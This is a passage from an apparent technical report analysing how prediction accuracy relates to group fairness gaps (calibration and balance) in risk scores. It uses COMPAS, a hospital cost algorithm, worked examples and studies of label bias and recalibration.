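*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) derives equivalent formulas and graphs them, with the average score in the negative class on the horizontal axis and the average shortfall in the positive class on the vertical axis. Each group's straight line from Kleinberg and colleagues' proof has a slope of (1 − μ_g)/μ_g and starts at the origin, which represents perfect prediction. The line ends at the score that gives every member the group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues show that no calibrated score can do worse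 than this.

The balance gaps are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two groups' points on this graph. If a new model moves both points towards the origin by the same fraction, both distances shrink by that fraction. If it moves only one point, one of the distances can grow. Small calibration errors have little effect on this. If a group's scores are off by 0.02 on average, the two quantities that both equalled B_g above can differ by at most 0.04.

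The graph also explains a failed attempt to repair COMPAS. Pleiss and colleagues tried to give Black and white non-reoffenders the same average score by making the scores for white defendants less accurate while keeping them calibrated, but this was impossible. ProPublica's counts suggest why. Suppose each defendant's score is the reoffending rate among defendants of the same race with the same rating, high or low. Black non-reoffenders then have an average score of 0.48 and white ones 0.36. Making the scores for white defendants completely uninformative would raise the white non-reoffenders' average only to 0.39, the white base rate. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most meaningful change would be to predict better for Black defendants, using more data or better features.

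### A worked example

In this example, two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% (group 1) and 30% (group 0), so D is 0.208. The table shows a model as it goes from having no information about individuals to predicting perfectly. The figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

| Score | MSE | Net total | Absolute total | δ_C | Balance gap, negative class | Balance gap, positive class |
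|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial proxy for group | 0.236 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Full proxy for group | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full proxy, then error halved in both groups | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full proxy, then error halved in group 0 only | 0.178 | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
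| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the model gives everyone the same score, the overall base rate of 0.4, so there are no balance gaps. The calibration gap is 20 points, because people with that score reoffend 50% of the time in one group and 30% in the other.

The model now gets a full proxy, a feature that reveals which group a person belongs to and nothing else. In a completely segregated city, a postcode would be such a feature. The model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.3. These scores are calibrated within groups, so the calibration gap is zero, but both balance gaps rise from 0 to 0.20. The MSE and both totals fall by 4%, even though non-reoffenders in group 1 are worse off because their scores have risen.

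A partial proxy for group membership can lower a weighted sum of gaps such as δ_C without narrowing any of the gaps. Suppose the feature matches group membership for 80% of people in each group and is otherwise uninformative. The model now gives scores of 0.46 and 0.34. Among people with the same score, members of group 1 still reoffend 20 points more often than members of group 0, as they did at the start. But δ_C has fallen from 0.050 to 0.032, because most people with a given score now come from the same group, and Elzayn and Goldin's weights are smaller where the groups are less mixed.

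Next, suppose the court collects features that are informative about individuals. If these features halve the Brier score in both groups and the scores stay calibrated, everything that remains in the table also halves, as one would hope from better prediction.

Suppose instead that the court finds a questionnaire that works only for group 0. It assigns a 65% risk to 46% of that group and no risk to the other 54%, which halves the group's Brier score. Everyone in group 1 keeps a score of 0.5. The overall MSE falls from 0.230 to 0.178. But non-reoffenders in group 0 now average 0.15 instead of 0.30, so the gap in the negative class widens to 0.35. Reoffenders in group 0 now score 0.65 instead of 0.30, which is more than the 0.50 of reoffenders in group 1, so the gap in the positive class changes sign. The weights on the two gaps are 0.146 and 0.094, and their contributions are 0.051 and −0.014.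 The net total therefore falls by 23% to 0.037, while the absolute total, which ignores the signs, rises by 36% to 0.065.

A questionnaire that worked only for group 1 would do less damage. The absolute total would be 0.049, barely above the 0.048 of the full proxy. The gap would be −0.05 in the negative class but still a large 0.45 in the positive class.

How uneven does an improvement have to be before a gap grows? Suppose that, starting from the full proxy, new features explain a share a of the variation in group 1 and a share b in group 0. Then

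$$\delta_B(0)=0.2-0.5a+0.3b,\qquad \delta_B(1)=0.2+0.5a-0.7b$$

For small improvements, the gap in the negative class grows if b is more than about 1.7 times a, and the gap in the positive class grows if a is more than 1.4 times b. Between these limits both gaps shrink, so the gains only need to be fairly similar. Whether they are in practice depends on how informative the features and training data are about each group.

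Very accurate prediction shrinks both balance gaps, however the gains are spread. With two groups of equal size, neither group's Brier score can be more than twice the overall MSE. The formulas for calibrated scores then imply that the gap is at most 4 times the MSE in the negative class and at most 6.7 times the MSE in the positive class. If the MSE is below 0.03, neither gap can be larger than the 0.20 that the full proxy produced. These limits are of little use to a court, because COMPAS has an MSE of 0.226 in the Broward County data.

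### Average scores and selection rates

The difference between the groups' average scores follows a different path. Dividing the line Cov(Y, G) = δ_C + Cov(Z, G) from the main derivation by Var(G) gives

$$\text{average-score gap}=\text{base-rate gap}-\frac{\delta_C}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

In the example, the average-score gap is 0 when everyone has the same score, 0.07 with the partial proxy and 0.20 with the full proxy. It then stays at 0.20 up to perfect prediction. Any score that is calibrated within groups has an average-score gap equal to the base-rate gap, however accurate it is. In ProPublica's counts, if each person's score is the overall reoffending rate for their category, high or low, the groups' average scores are 7 points apart. Their base rates are 12 points apart, and the calibration gaps account for the other 5 points.

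The gap between the groups' average scores can also approach the base-rate gap from above. If a model relies heavily on a feature that exaggerates the difference between the groups, δ_C is negative and the average scores are further apart than the base rates. Better features would then bring the averages closer together. In both cases the gap ends at the base-rate gap, which is zero only if the base rates are equal.

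Selection rates are less predictable because they also depend on the threshold. Suppose the court in the example uses the full proxy and flags everyone with a score above 0.4. It flags all of group 1 and none of group 0, a selection-rate gap of 100 points. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, it flags nobody and the gap is zero. With perfect prediction, either threshold produces a gap of 20 points.

As a model receives more informative features, its selection-rate gap can rise far above the base-rate gap and later come back down. COMPAS may be an example, since its selection-rate gap is 24 points and perfect prediction would reduce it to 12. Someone who wants equal selection rates would probably object to the first informative features a model receives, but might welcome later ones.

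### Whether the gaps belong in one sum

Elzayn and Goldin note that their equation lets gaps in one direction offset gaps in another, but say they are not claiming that such offsets are ethically acceptable. A regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about the sum of the gaps' absolute values, could aim to minimize that and treat the equation as a constraint on what is achievable.

This is reasonable, but their conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements does not carry over to those goals. Suppose the court with the questionnaire for group 0 stops using it. Its predictions get worse and the net total rises from 0.037 to 0.048. But the absolute total falls from 0.065 to 0.048 and the largest gap falls from 0.35 to 0.20, so a regulator who wanted to reduce either of those would approve.

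I'd be wrong to call that a victory for fairness, someone in group 0 might say, and they would have a point.

Dropping the questionnaire would help nobody in group 1, since they all have a score of 0.5 with or without it, and more than half of group 0 would lose the evidence that they pose no risk. Under the absolute total, any improvement for only one group counts as a harm, even when nobody in the other group is worse off. But members of group 1 could fairly ask why the court found good questions only for group 0.

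Economists have long had other ways of adding up inequality. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow one of them. They assign each person a benefit, which for a loan is 1 if the decision is correct, 2 if the person gets a loan that they will not repay, and 0 if the lender turns down someone who would have repaid. They then measure how unequal the benefits are, using half the squared coefficient of variation:

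$$I=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\bar b}\right)^2-1\right]$$

Here b_i is person i's benefit and b̄ is the average. Because the formula squares the benefits, one person's deviation from the average never cancels another's. The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average benefit, and the within-group part is the rest.

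Speicher and colleagues apply the index to yes/no decisions, but the benefit can also be calculated from scores, as 1 + Z − Y. With global calibration the average benefit is then 1, so the index is exactly half the MSE and always falls when the MSE does. When the court adopts the questionnaire for group 0, the index falls from 0.115 to 0.089, although the absolute total rises. Moving from one score for everyone to the full proxy also looks like a pure gain by this measure, because the between-group part drops from 0.005 to zero, even though both balance gaps rise to 0.20.

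For yes/no decisions, the link with accuracy is weaker. Speicher and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest percent correct does not always have the lowest index. They also tested three kinds of model on the COMPAS data and on census income data, and reported "no definitive correlation" between accuracy and between-group unfairness. The most accurate decisions had some of the lowest between-group unfairness on the income data, but not on the COMPAS data. These test results are weak evidence about the effect of better prediction, because the experiment varied the threshold, not the model, and measured accuracy as percent correct.

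On the COMPAS data, their three models were correct 65% to 67% of the time and had similar overall indices, but the between-group part was much smaller for one of them, a random forest, under some ways of dividing people into groups. So models that are about equally accurate can treat groups quite differently. The between-group part was also relatively tiny. For one of the models it peaked at about 0.01, while the overall index peaked near 0.6. Most of the inequality was between people in the same group, which neither the net nor the absolute total measures.

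A longer list of gaps would not solve the problem, because Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. For example, suppose that every non-reoffender in one group has a score of 0.3, while half of those in a second group have a score of 0 and half have 0.6. The averages are equal, so there is no balance gap. But if the court flags everyone above 0.5, the false positive rate is 0% in the first group and 50% in the second. The court could add a check at that threshold, but the groups could still differ at a different threshold.

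The proof generalises this idea. Many fairness criteria compare the groups' averages of some function of people's features. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a direction along which to measure it. The vector can have no component along any of a finite number of directions, and the groups then always violate some other criterion. Unlike the older impossibility theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. Under some assumptions about how smooth the difference is, checking more criteria shrinks the largest violation that could remain, but never to zero.

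The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because it counts every difference between the groups' data as a possible unfairness. The violated criterion might concern something nobody cares about, such as a difference in average height. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a total of zero as proof of fairness, but we can't use it to decide which gaps to worry about.

### Which gaps are unfair

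That choice matters because the full proxy in the example removes all of the unfairness if only calibration gaps are unfair, but creates all of it if only balance gaps are.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the standard group metrics are not necessary for fairness. In his example, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, people receive coins with known chances of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose chance is above 50%. Hedden shows that the algorithm can violate most of the metrics even though it correctly uses the only relevant fact about each person.

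Suppose everyone in room A has a coin with a 60% chance of heads, while in room B half of the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 30% chance, so the base rate is 60% in both rooms. The algorithm predicts heads for everyone in room A, so its false positive rate is 100% there, compared with 12.5% in room B. Scores equal to the coins' true chances are calibrated in both rooms, but people whose coins land tails have an average score of 0.60 in room A and 0.375 in room B. The net total is zero because the base rates are equal, while the absolute total is 0.045. No better prediction is possible, and it's hard to see how anyone in room A has been wronged.

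The rooms have the same base rate, so under the formulas their balance gaps come from the difference in u_g. It is 1 in room A and 0.625 in room B because the coins in room A are harder to tell apart. Nobody can change that, whereas a defendant's risk depends on which facts the court has collected and how well those facts predict behaviour in that defendant's group. *People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden, argues that predictions about people are usually of a morally different type from predictions about coins, and that group metrics may still be relevant to most predictions about people. This argument seems right but limited. Hedden's example shows that a balance gap can arise without unfairness, but a court would need some reason to think that its own gap arose in the same way.

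Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a conclusion similar to Hedden's about false positive rates. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. In both sections, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, and section 2 has 10. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 and to 4 of the 10, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. Filbert, an A student in section 2 who got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an A student in section 1.

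Long thinks Filbert has a complaint about the mistake but not about how the teacher treated his section. A paper with a B had a 20% chance of deserving an A in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. If nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, the difference in rates is not unfair to them.

In the example, though, the teacher recognises 80% of the B papers in both sections, but misjudges 40% of the A papers in section 2 and only 10% in section 1. Something must make the A papers in section 2 harder to recognise, and whether Long is right depends on what it is. If those papers are closer to the borderline, Long is probably right. If the teacher is bad at reading a style that is common in section 2, Filbert has a reason to wish he had learned to write in section 1.

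Long's other main argument does not depend on this. With calibrated scores and different base rates, equalising false positive rates means using different thresholds for the two groups. Suppose a city gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants. It would then refuse money to some of them while paying white defendants with the same risk. It is hard to believe that fairness requires this.

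He allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining a large share of the harmless people in a community may do more damage than spreading the same number of detentions more widely, and a gap in false positive rates can be a symptom of miscalibration. He also thinks that a calibrated tool can be unfair if it is less accurate than it could be, since it exposes people to more risk of error than necessary. So he thinks greater accuracy can make a procedure fairer even while an error-rate gap widens.

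Some writers also doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and he sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, start from his definition of discrimination, under which a practice normally has to make members of a group worse off than others. In one of their examples, a recommendation system's miscalibrated scores make one group worse off. In another, a decision-maker's miscalibrated scores do not, because how people fare depends on the error rates, which are equal across groups. If they are right, the same calibration gap can be unfair in one application and harmless in another, so no fixed set of weights could measure unfairness in both.

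## Wrong labels, miscalibrated scores and outcomes with more than two values

Elzayn and Goldin's equation assumes that the recorded outcome is the true one, that the score is globally calibrated, that the outcome is yes-or-no and that there are two groups. Wrong labels are probably the most serious threat in practice, because someone who has only those labels can't tell that they are wrong.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

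Suppose a court deals with 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, and 30% of each group go on to commit a crime. The police arrest everyone who commits a crime, but they also wrongly arrest 200 of the 700 innocent people in group 1. The court's data count every arrest as reoffending, so the recorded base rates are 50% for group 1 and 30% for group 2.

A model that predicts arrests perfectly has an MSE of zero on these data, and every gap the court can measure is also zero. But it flags 200 of the 700 innocent people in group 1 and none of those in group 0, so its true false positive rates are 28.6% and 0%.

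In this example, greater accuracy widens the real gap between the groups. If the court gives everyone the same score, the measured net total is 0.050, and innocent people have the same average score in both groups. When the model predicts arrests perfectly, the measured total falls to zero, but innocent people in group 1 score 0.286 higher on average than those in group 0.

To the court, a model that predicted crime itself perfectly would look both less accurate and less fair than the one that copies the police's mistakes. It would miss 200 of the 500 recorded reoffenders in group 1, a false negative rate of 40%, compared with 0% in group 0. Its derived score would have an MSE of 0.086 and a net total of 0.018.

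The net total would not reveal the problem even if the court learned the truth, because the true base rates are equal and every globally calibrated score therefore has a net total of zero. Of the people the arrest model flags, 75% really reoffend, so their calibrated score is 0.75. With that score, innocent people in group 1 score 21 points higher on average than those in group 0, but flagged people in group 1 reoffend 40 points less often than flagged people in group 0. These two gaps cancel exactly once weighted, while the absolute total is 0.075.

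ProPublica's COMPAS data have a similar weakness, since they count a new arrest within two years as reoffending. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) points out that this assumes no crime goes uncaught. If the police catch a larger share of one group's crimes, part of the recorded 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing, and a more accurate model would learn that part too.

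### Health costs as a measure of health

The best-documented real case is a commercial tool used in American hospitals to pick patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex health needs. The tool predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) linked the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to the patients' bills and medical records.

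As a predictor of costs, the tool had almost no calibration gap between Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

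They estimated the effect of replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically enrolled patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models in the same way on different labels. The model trained on costs was better at finding expensive patients. The patients with the top 3% of its scores accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for a model trained on chronic conditions. But only 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% for the other model. Choosing the model that predicted costs more accurately would therefore have led to selecting far fewer Black patients.

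Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then built a version that predicted a mix of costs and health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* puts the reduction at 84%, from nearly 50,000 uncounted chronic conditions among Black patients to fewer than 8,000. By either figure, changing the label reduced the bias far more than better prediction of the old label could have.

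### Experiments with corrupted labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare two labels because the hospital recorded both. Where only one label exists, researchers usually corrupt it deliberately and measure the effect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this with seven datasets, dividing one of them into groups in two ways. In each dataset, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as "good credit risk", to unfavourable ones. In a separate experiment, they removed members of that group from the training data. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each run ten times.

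The table shows the gap in true positive rate between groups. The "proxies" column shows how well a second model could use the other features to tell the groups apart, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

| Dataset and grouping | Proxies | Original data | Group left out of training | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest images, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
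| Census income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Census income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

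Leaving a group out of the training data entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight rows. Changing 20% of its favourable labels widened the gap significantly in four, and changing all of them produced some very large gaps.

Wrong labels did the most damage where the proxies for group membership were strong. A model can reproduce errors specific to one group only if its features at least roughly identify that group's members. In the employment data they mostly didn't, and the wrong labels lowered the true positive rate in both groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely related to group membership, wrong labels widened the gap less. So proxies that remove calibration gaps when the labels are correct also let the model learn one group's labeling errors when the labels are wrong.

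Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Doing so gave a smaller gap in six of the eight rows when 20% of the labels were wrong, but in five of those six the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. This is weak evidence for such a drastic policy. The test labels were also "unbiased" only in that nobody had altered them, and the COMPAS row still uses arrests as the true outcome.

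Wick and colleagues asked whether fairness really reduces accuracy, given that researchers normally measure accuracy on labels that may be biased. They treated the COMPAS labels as true, selected test data in which both groups had the same base rate, and then corrupted labels at varying rates. They trained several classifiers on the corrupted labels and required some of them to select both groups at similar rates. The classifiers with more equal selection rates were often less accurate on the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary classifier on the true labels.

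This makes sense because if the true base rates are equal, a model that gets closer to the truth should also get closer to equal selection rates. Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption comes close to begging the question, but point out that a random classifier also has equal selection rates, so equal rates alone don't guarantee accuracy. When they dropped the assumption of equal base rates, enforcing equal selection rates lowered accuracy on the true labels until enough labels were wrong, and then raised it. NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, said its reviewers found the experiments weak but accepted the paper for the importance of its idea.

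A later paper, *ABCFair* (2024), supports the idea with real labels. It tested fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label. The usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness appeared on the biased labels, but the fairer models were also more accurate on the unbiased ones. This is only one dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

Equalising selection rates does not always correct for wrong labels. In a simulation of lending, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that equal selection rates removed all the group gaps, but only because the simulation had shifted one group's labels by a uniform amount. Every other fairness constraint failed because it relied on the biased label. The kind of error matters too. *How to be fair?* (2024), which revisits Wick and colleagues' results, found that reweighting the training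 data corrected for a skewed sample but not for wrong labels.

### Detecting wrong labels

The court in the example probably could not have discovered the wrongful arrests from its own data with any test that takes the labels as given. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, estimate how unfair the relationship between features and outcomes is before anyone trains a model, reasoning that any accurate model will inherit that unfairness. This helps separate a model's faults from those of its data. But their estimates use recorded outcomes, so the wrongful arrests would look like real crimes.

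Other methods look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. Ceccon and colleagues compare how well a model separates positives from negatives in each group, because wrong labels should be harder to predict. The measure rose with the share of wrong labels in nearly all of their datasets, but barely changed on COMPAS. It also can't distinguish wrong labels in a group from behaviour that is harder to predict.

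Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, look for places where a model confidently disagrees with a human label. They use images in which people have outlined an object, such as a skin lesion, and measure whether the outlines for one group tend to be too large or too small. They warn that the model may be wrong rather than the label. The method would also fail if the errors in one group were regular enough for the model to learn them, as in the example of the perfect arrest predictor.

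Sometimes the label is missing instead of wrong. A bank normally finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the people a bank accepts from both groups could be equally creditworthy even if the groups overall are not. The bank can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in those predictions then distort the measured gaps between the groups.

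### Scores without global calibration

Global calibration is easier to check than whether the labels are right, because it concerns only scores and recorded outcomes. The main derivation used it to replace E[Y | Z] with Z. Without that step, sorting people by score and then by outcome gives

$$\delta_C=\mathrm{Cov}(Y,G)-\mathrm{Cov}(E[Y\mid Z],\,G)$$

$$\delta_B=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,G)-\mathrm{Cov}(E[Z\mid Y],\,E[G\mid Y])$$

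With global calibration, Cov(E[Y | Z], G) and Cov(Z, G) are the same and cancel when the two lines are added. Without it, their difference remains. For a yes-or-no outcome, Cov(Y, G) is D × Var(Y), where D is group 1's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives, and the last covariance is D × Cov(Y, Z). So

$$\delta_B+\delta_C=D\times\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z-E[Y\mid Z],\;G\big)$$

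The quantity Z − E[Y | Z] is how much a score overstates the average outcome of the people who have it. The extra term at the end equals Var(G) times the difference between the groups in average overstatement. If every score is 5 points too high, the MSE is worse but the extra term is zero, because the error affects both groups equally. The term matters when one group has more of the overstated scores.

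The effect can be large. The table again uses two equally sized groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a model whose only input is each person's group.

| Score in group 1 | Score in group 0 | MSE | First term | Extra term | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
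| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.233 | 0.049 | −0.025 | 0.024 |
| 0.4001 | 0.3999 | 0.240 | 0.050 | −0.050 | 0.000 |

Suppose the court replaces a score of 0.40 for everyone with scores of 0.55 and 0.25, which exaggerate the difference between the groups. The MSE falls, but the net total rises by 44%. Without global calibration, a more accurate model can therefore have a larger net total even for a yes-or-no outcome.

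The scores in the last row are almost useless, yet their net total is practically zero. People in different groups never have exactly the same score, so all the calibration gaps have a weight of zero, and the scores differ so little that the balance gap is negligible. A company could exploit this to make a bad model look fair. An auditor could catch it by checking global calibration, or by sorting scores into ranges before comparing the groups.

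Recalibration removes the extra term. It replaces each score with the average outcome among the people who received it, so 0.55 becomes 0.50 and 0.25 becomes 0.30. The court can do this without knowing anyone's group. Elzayn and Goldin recalibrate their own models with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing function from old scores to outcomes. Recalibration never raises the MSE, but it can raise the net total. If the original scores were 0.45 and 0.35 instead, they would also become 0.50 and 0.30, and the total would double from 0.024 to 0.048.

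Recalibration is valid only for the population that supplied the outcomes. Suppose the court has calibrated scores of 0.50 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 0, then a jobs programme lowers group 1's reoffending rate to 30%. The base rates are now equal, so D is zero and a globally calibrated score would have a net total of zero. But the court still uses the old scores, which overstate the risk by 20 percentage points in group 1 and not at all in group 0. The extra term is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, slightly more than the net total before the programme.

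A change in the mix of groups can have a similar effect even if nobody's risk changes. The partial proxy in the earlier example gave scores of 0.46 and 0.34, which were right on average when the groups were the same size. In a county where group 1 makes up 80% of defendants, people with those scores reoffend 49% and 40% of the time. The lower score is off by 6 percentage points and the higher by 3, and a larger share of group 0 than of group 1 has the lower score. Elzayn and Goldin list population changes among the limitations of their result. A court that buys a tool developed elsewhere should expect to recalibrate it.

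### Outcomes with more than two values

Many models predict an amount, such as a patient's medical costs or the sale price of a house. If the score is globally calibrated, the general form from the main derivation still applies:

$$\delta_B+\delta_C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[G\mid Y],\;Y-E[Z\mid Y]\big)$$

E[G | Y] is group 1's share of the people with outcome Y, and Y − E[Z | Y] is how much the model underestimates those people on average. The MSE has a similar form, because under global calibration it equals Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Z):

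$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y,\;Y-E[Z\mid Y]\big)$$

The MSE therefore depends on how strongly underestimation rises with the outcome, and the net total depends on how strongly underestimation rises with group 1's share. For a yes-or-no outcome, these are equivalent apart from the constant D. When the outcome is an amount, a new model might reduce underestimation at some outcomes and increase it at others, and these changes can affect the two covariances differently.

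Elzayn and Goldin give another reason why MSE and the net total are less closely linked here. They say a model could lower its MSE without changing the net total, just by reducing the scatter of scores among people with the same outcome. This can't happen with a globally calibrated score, because its MSE depends only on the average score at each outcome. Their conclusion that greater accuracy can increase the net total is still correct.

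They also prove a limit on how large the total can be:

$$|\delta_B+\delta_C|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(E[G\mid Y])}\times\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The first factor measures how much the mix of groups varies with the outcome, and it can't be more than 0.5. The limit is proportional to the square root of the MSE, so cutting the MSE by 75% only halves the limit.

Their main example shows that the impossibility theorem can fail when the outcome is an amount. The outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model detects only whether it is above or below 0.5, and gives a score of 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly. Group 1 makes up 10% of people below 0.5 and 90% of people above it, and group membership is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Among people with a score of 0.25, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in both groups, so there is no calibration gap. People with the same outcome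 always get the same score, so there are no balance gaps either. All the gaps are zero even though the model is far from perfect and the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3.

Now suppose the model improves and can identify which third of the range the outcome is in. Its scores are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and its MSE falls from 0.0208 to 0.0093. But everyone in the middle third now gets a score of 1/2, even though most members of group 1 in that third have outcomes above 1/2, with an average of 0.57, and most members of group 0 have outcomes below it, with an average of 0.43. The improved model has a calibration gap of 13 points, up from zero, and a net total of 0.011.

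The table continues the example with finer bands. The last column is for a different population, in which group 1's share rises steadily from 10% to 90% across the range instead of jumping in the middle.

| Number of bands | MSE | Limit on the total (share jumps) | Net total (share jumps) | Net total (share rises steadily) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.115 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.017 |
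| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

When group 1's share jumps, the total goes up and down as the bands get finer, though the limit eventually forces it towards zero. If the share is instead a straight-line function of the outcome with slope b, the two covariances above give a net total of exactly b × MSE, so the total always falls in proportion to the MSE. A yes-or-no outcome is a special case of this, because a straight line can always be drawn through two points.

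The example with the jump is quite artificial, since few real groups would be evenly mixed on either side of a sharp boundary in the outcome. A richer group's share of homeowners, for instance, probably rises fairly smoothly with house price. If so, an assessor who predicts prices more accurately would usually reduce the net total too, but this would depend on the housing market and isn't mathematically guaranteed.

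Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility theorem also holds under weaker conditions than a straight-line relationship. As the outcome rises, group 1's share must either never fall or never rise. The average score must also change by no more than the outcome does. For example, if two houses differ in price by $10,000, their average predicted prices must differ by at most $10,000. Under these conditions, a globally calibrated score has at least one gap unless prediction is perfect or group 1's share is the same at every outcome.

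The second condition means that underestimation never falls as the outcome rises. If group 1's share also moves in only one direction, the association between the two can't reverse from one part of the range to another, so their covariance is zero only if one of them is constant. If underestimation is constant, calibration makes it zero everywhere, so the score equals the outcome. In the example with the jump, the second condition fails because the score rises from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes one half, while the outcome itself barely changes.

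### More than two groups

Elzayn and Goldin consider only one division into two groups and leave the rest to future work. Part of the extension is easy, because the proof works for any way of dividing people in two. With several groups, the court can compare each one with everyone else:

$$\text{net total for group }k=\mathrm{MSE}\times\big[P(k\mid Y=1)-P(k\mid Y=0)\big]$$

If a globally calibrated model's MSE falls by 10%, the net total for every group moves 10% closer to zero. The equation applies separately to each group, even when groups overlap, as Black defendants, women and Black women do. If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, their net totals add up to zero, because their shares of the positives and of the negatives both add up to 100%.

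However, comparing a group with everyone else can hide differences between individual groups. Suppose innocent people in three equal groups have average scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The middle group has no balance gap, because the other two also average 0.3, but its members could still complain that they score 0.1 higher on average than the first group.

The court could compare two groups directly by leaving everyone else out, as the COMPAS figures for Black and white defendants do. But a score that is calibrated for all defendants may not be calibrated for just those two groups, and the extra term can then return. The court would have to recalibrate the score for each pair of groups, and each pair would have its own MSE. A model that became more accurate overall could become less accurate for a particular pair, and its net total for that pair could grow.

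The number of overlapping groups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and many will contain too few people to measure any gap reliably. According to Rudoler and colleagues, Cherian and Candès have a method for this problem that puts statistical bounds on a model's performance in many groups at once, so an auditor can identify groups the model serves badly. The method is for auditing an existing model, so it doesn't show whether a more accurate one would serve those groups better.

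## Experiments that add or remove features

In feature ablation, researchers train the same kind of model on smaller and larger sets of features to study how better information affects gaps between groups. Extra features usually make a model more accurate, but some researchers report that the gaps shrink, others that they grow, and a few that the same feature can do either.

### The net total as features accumulate

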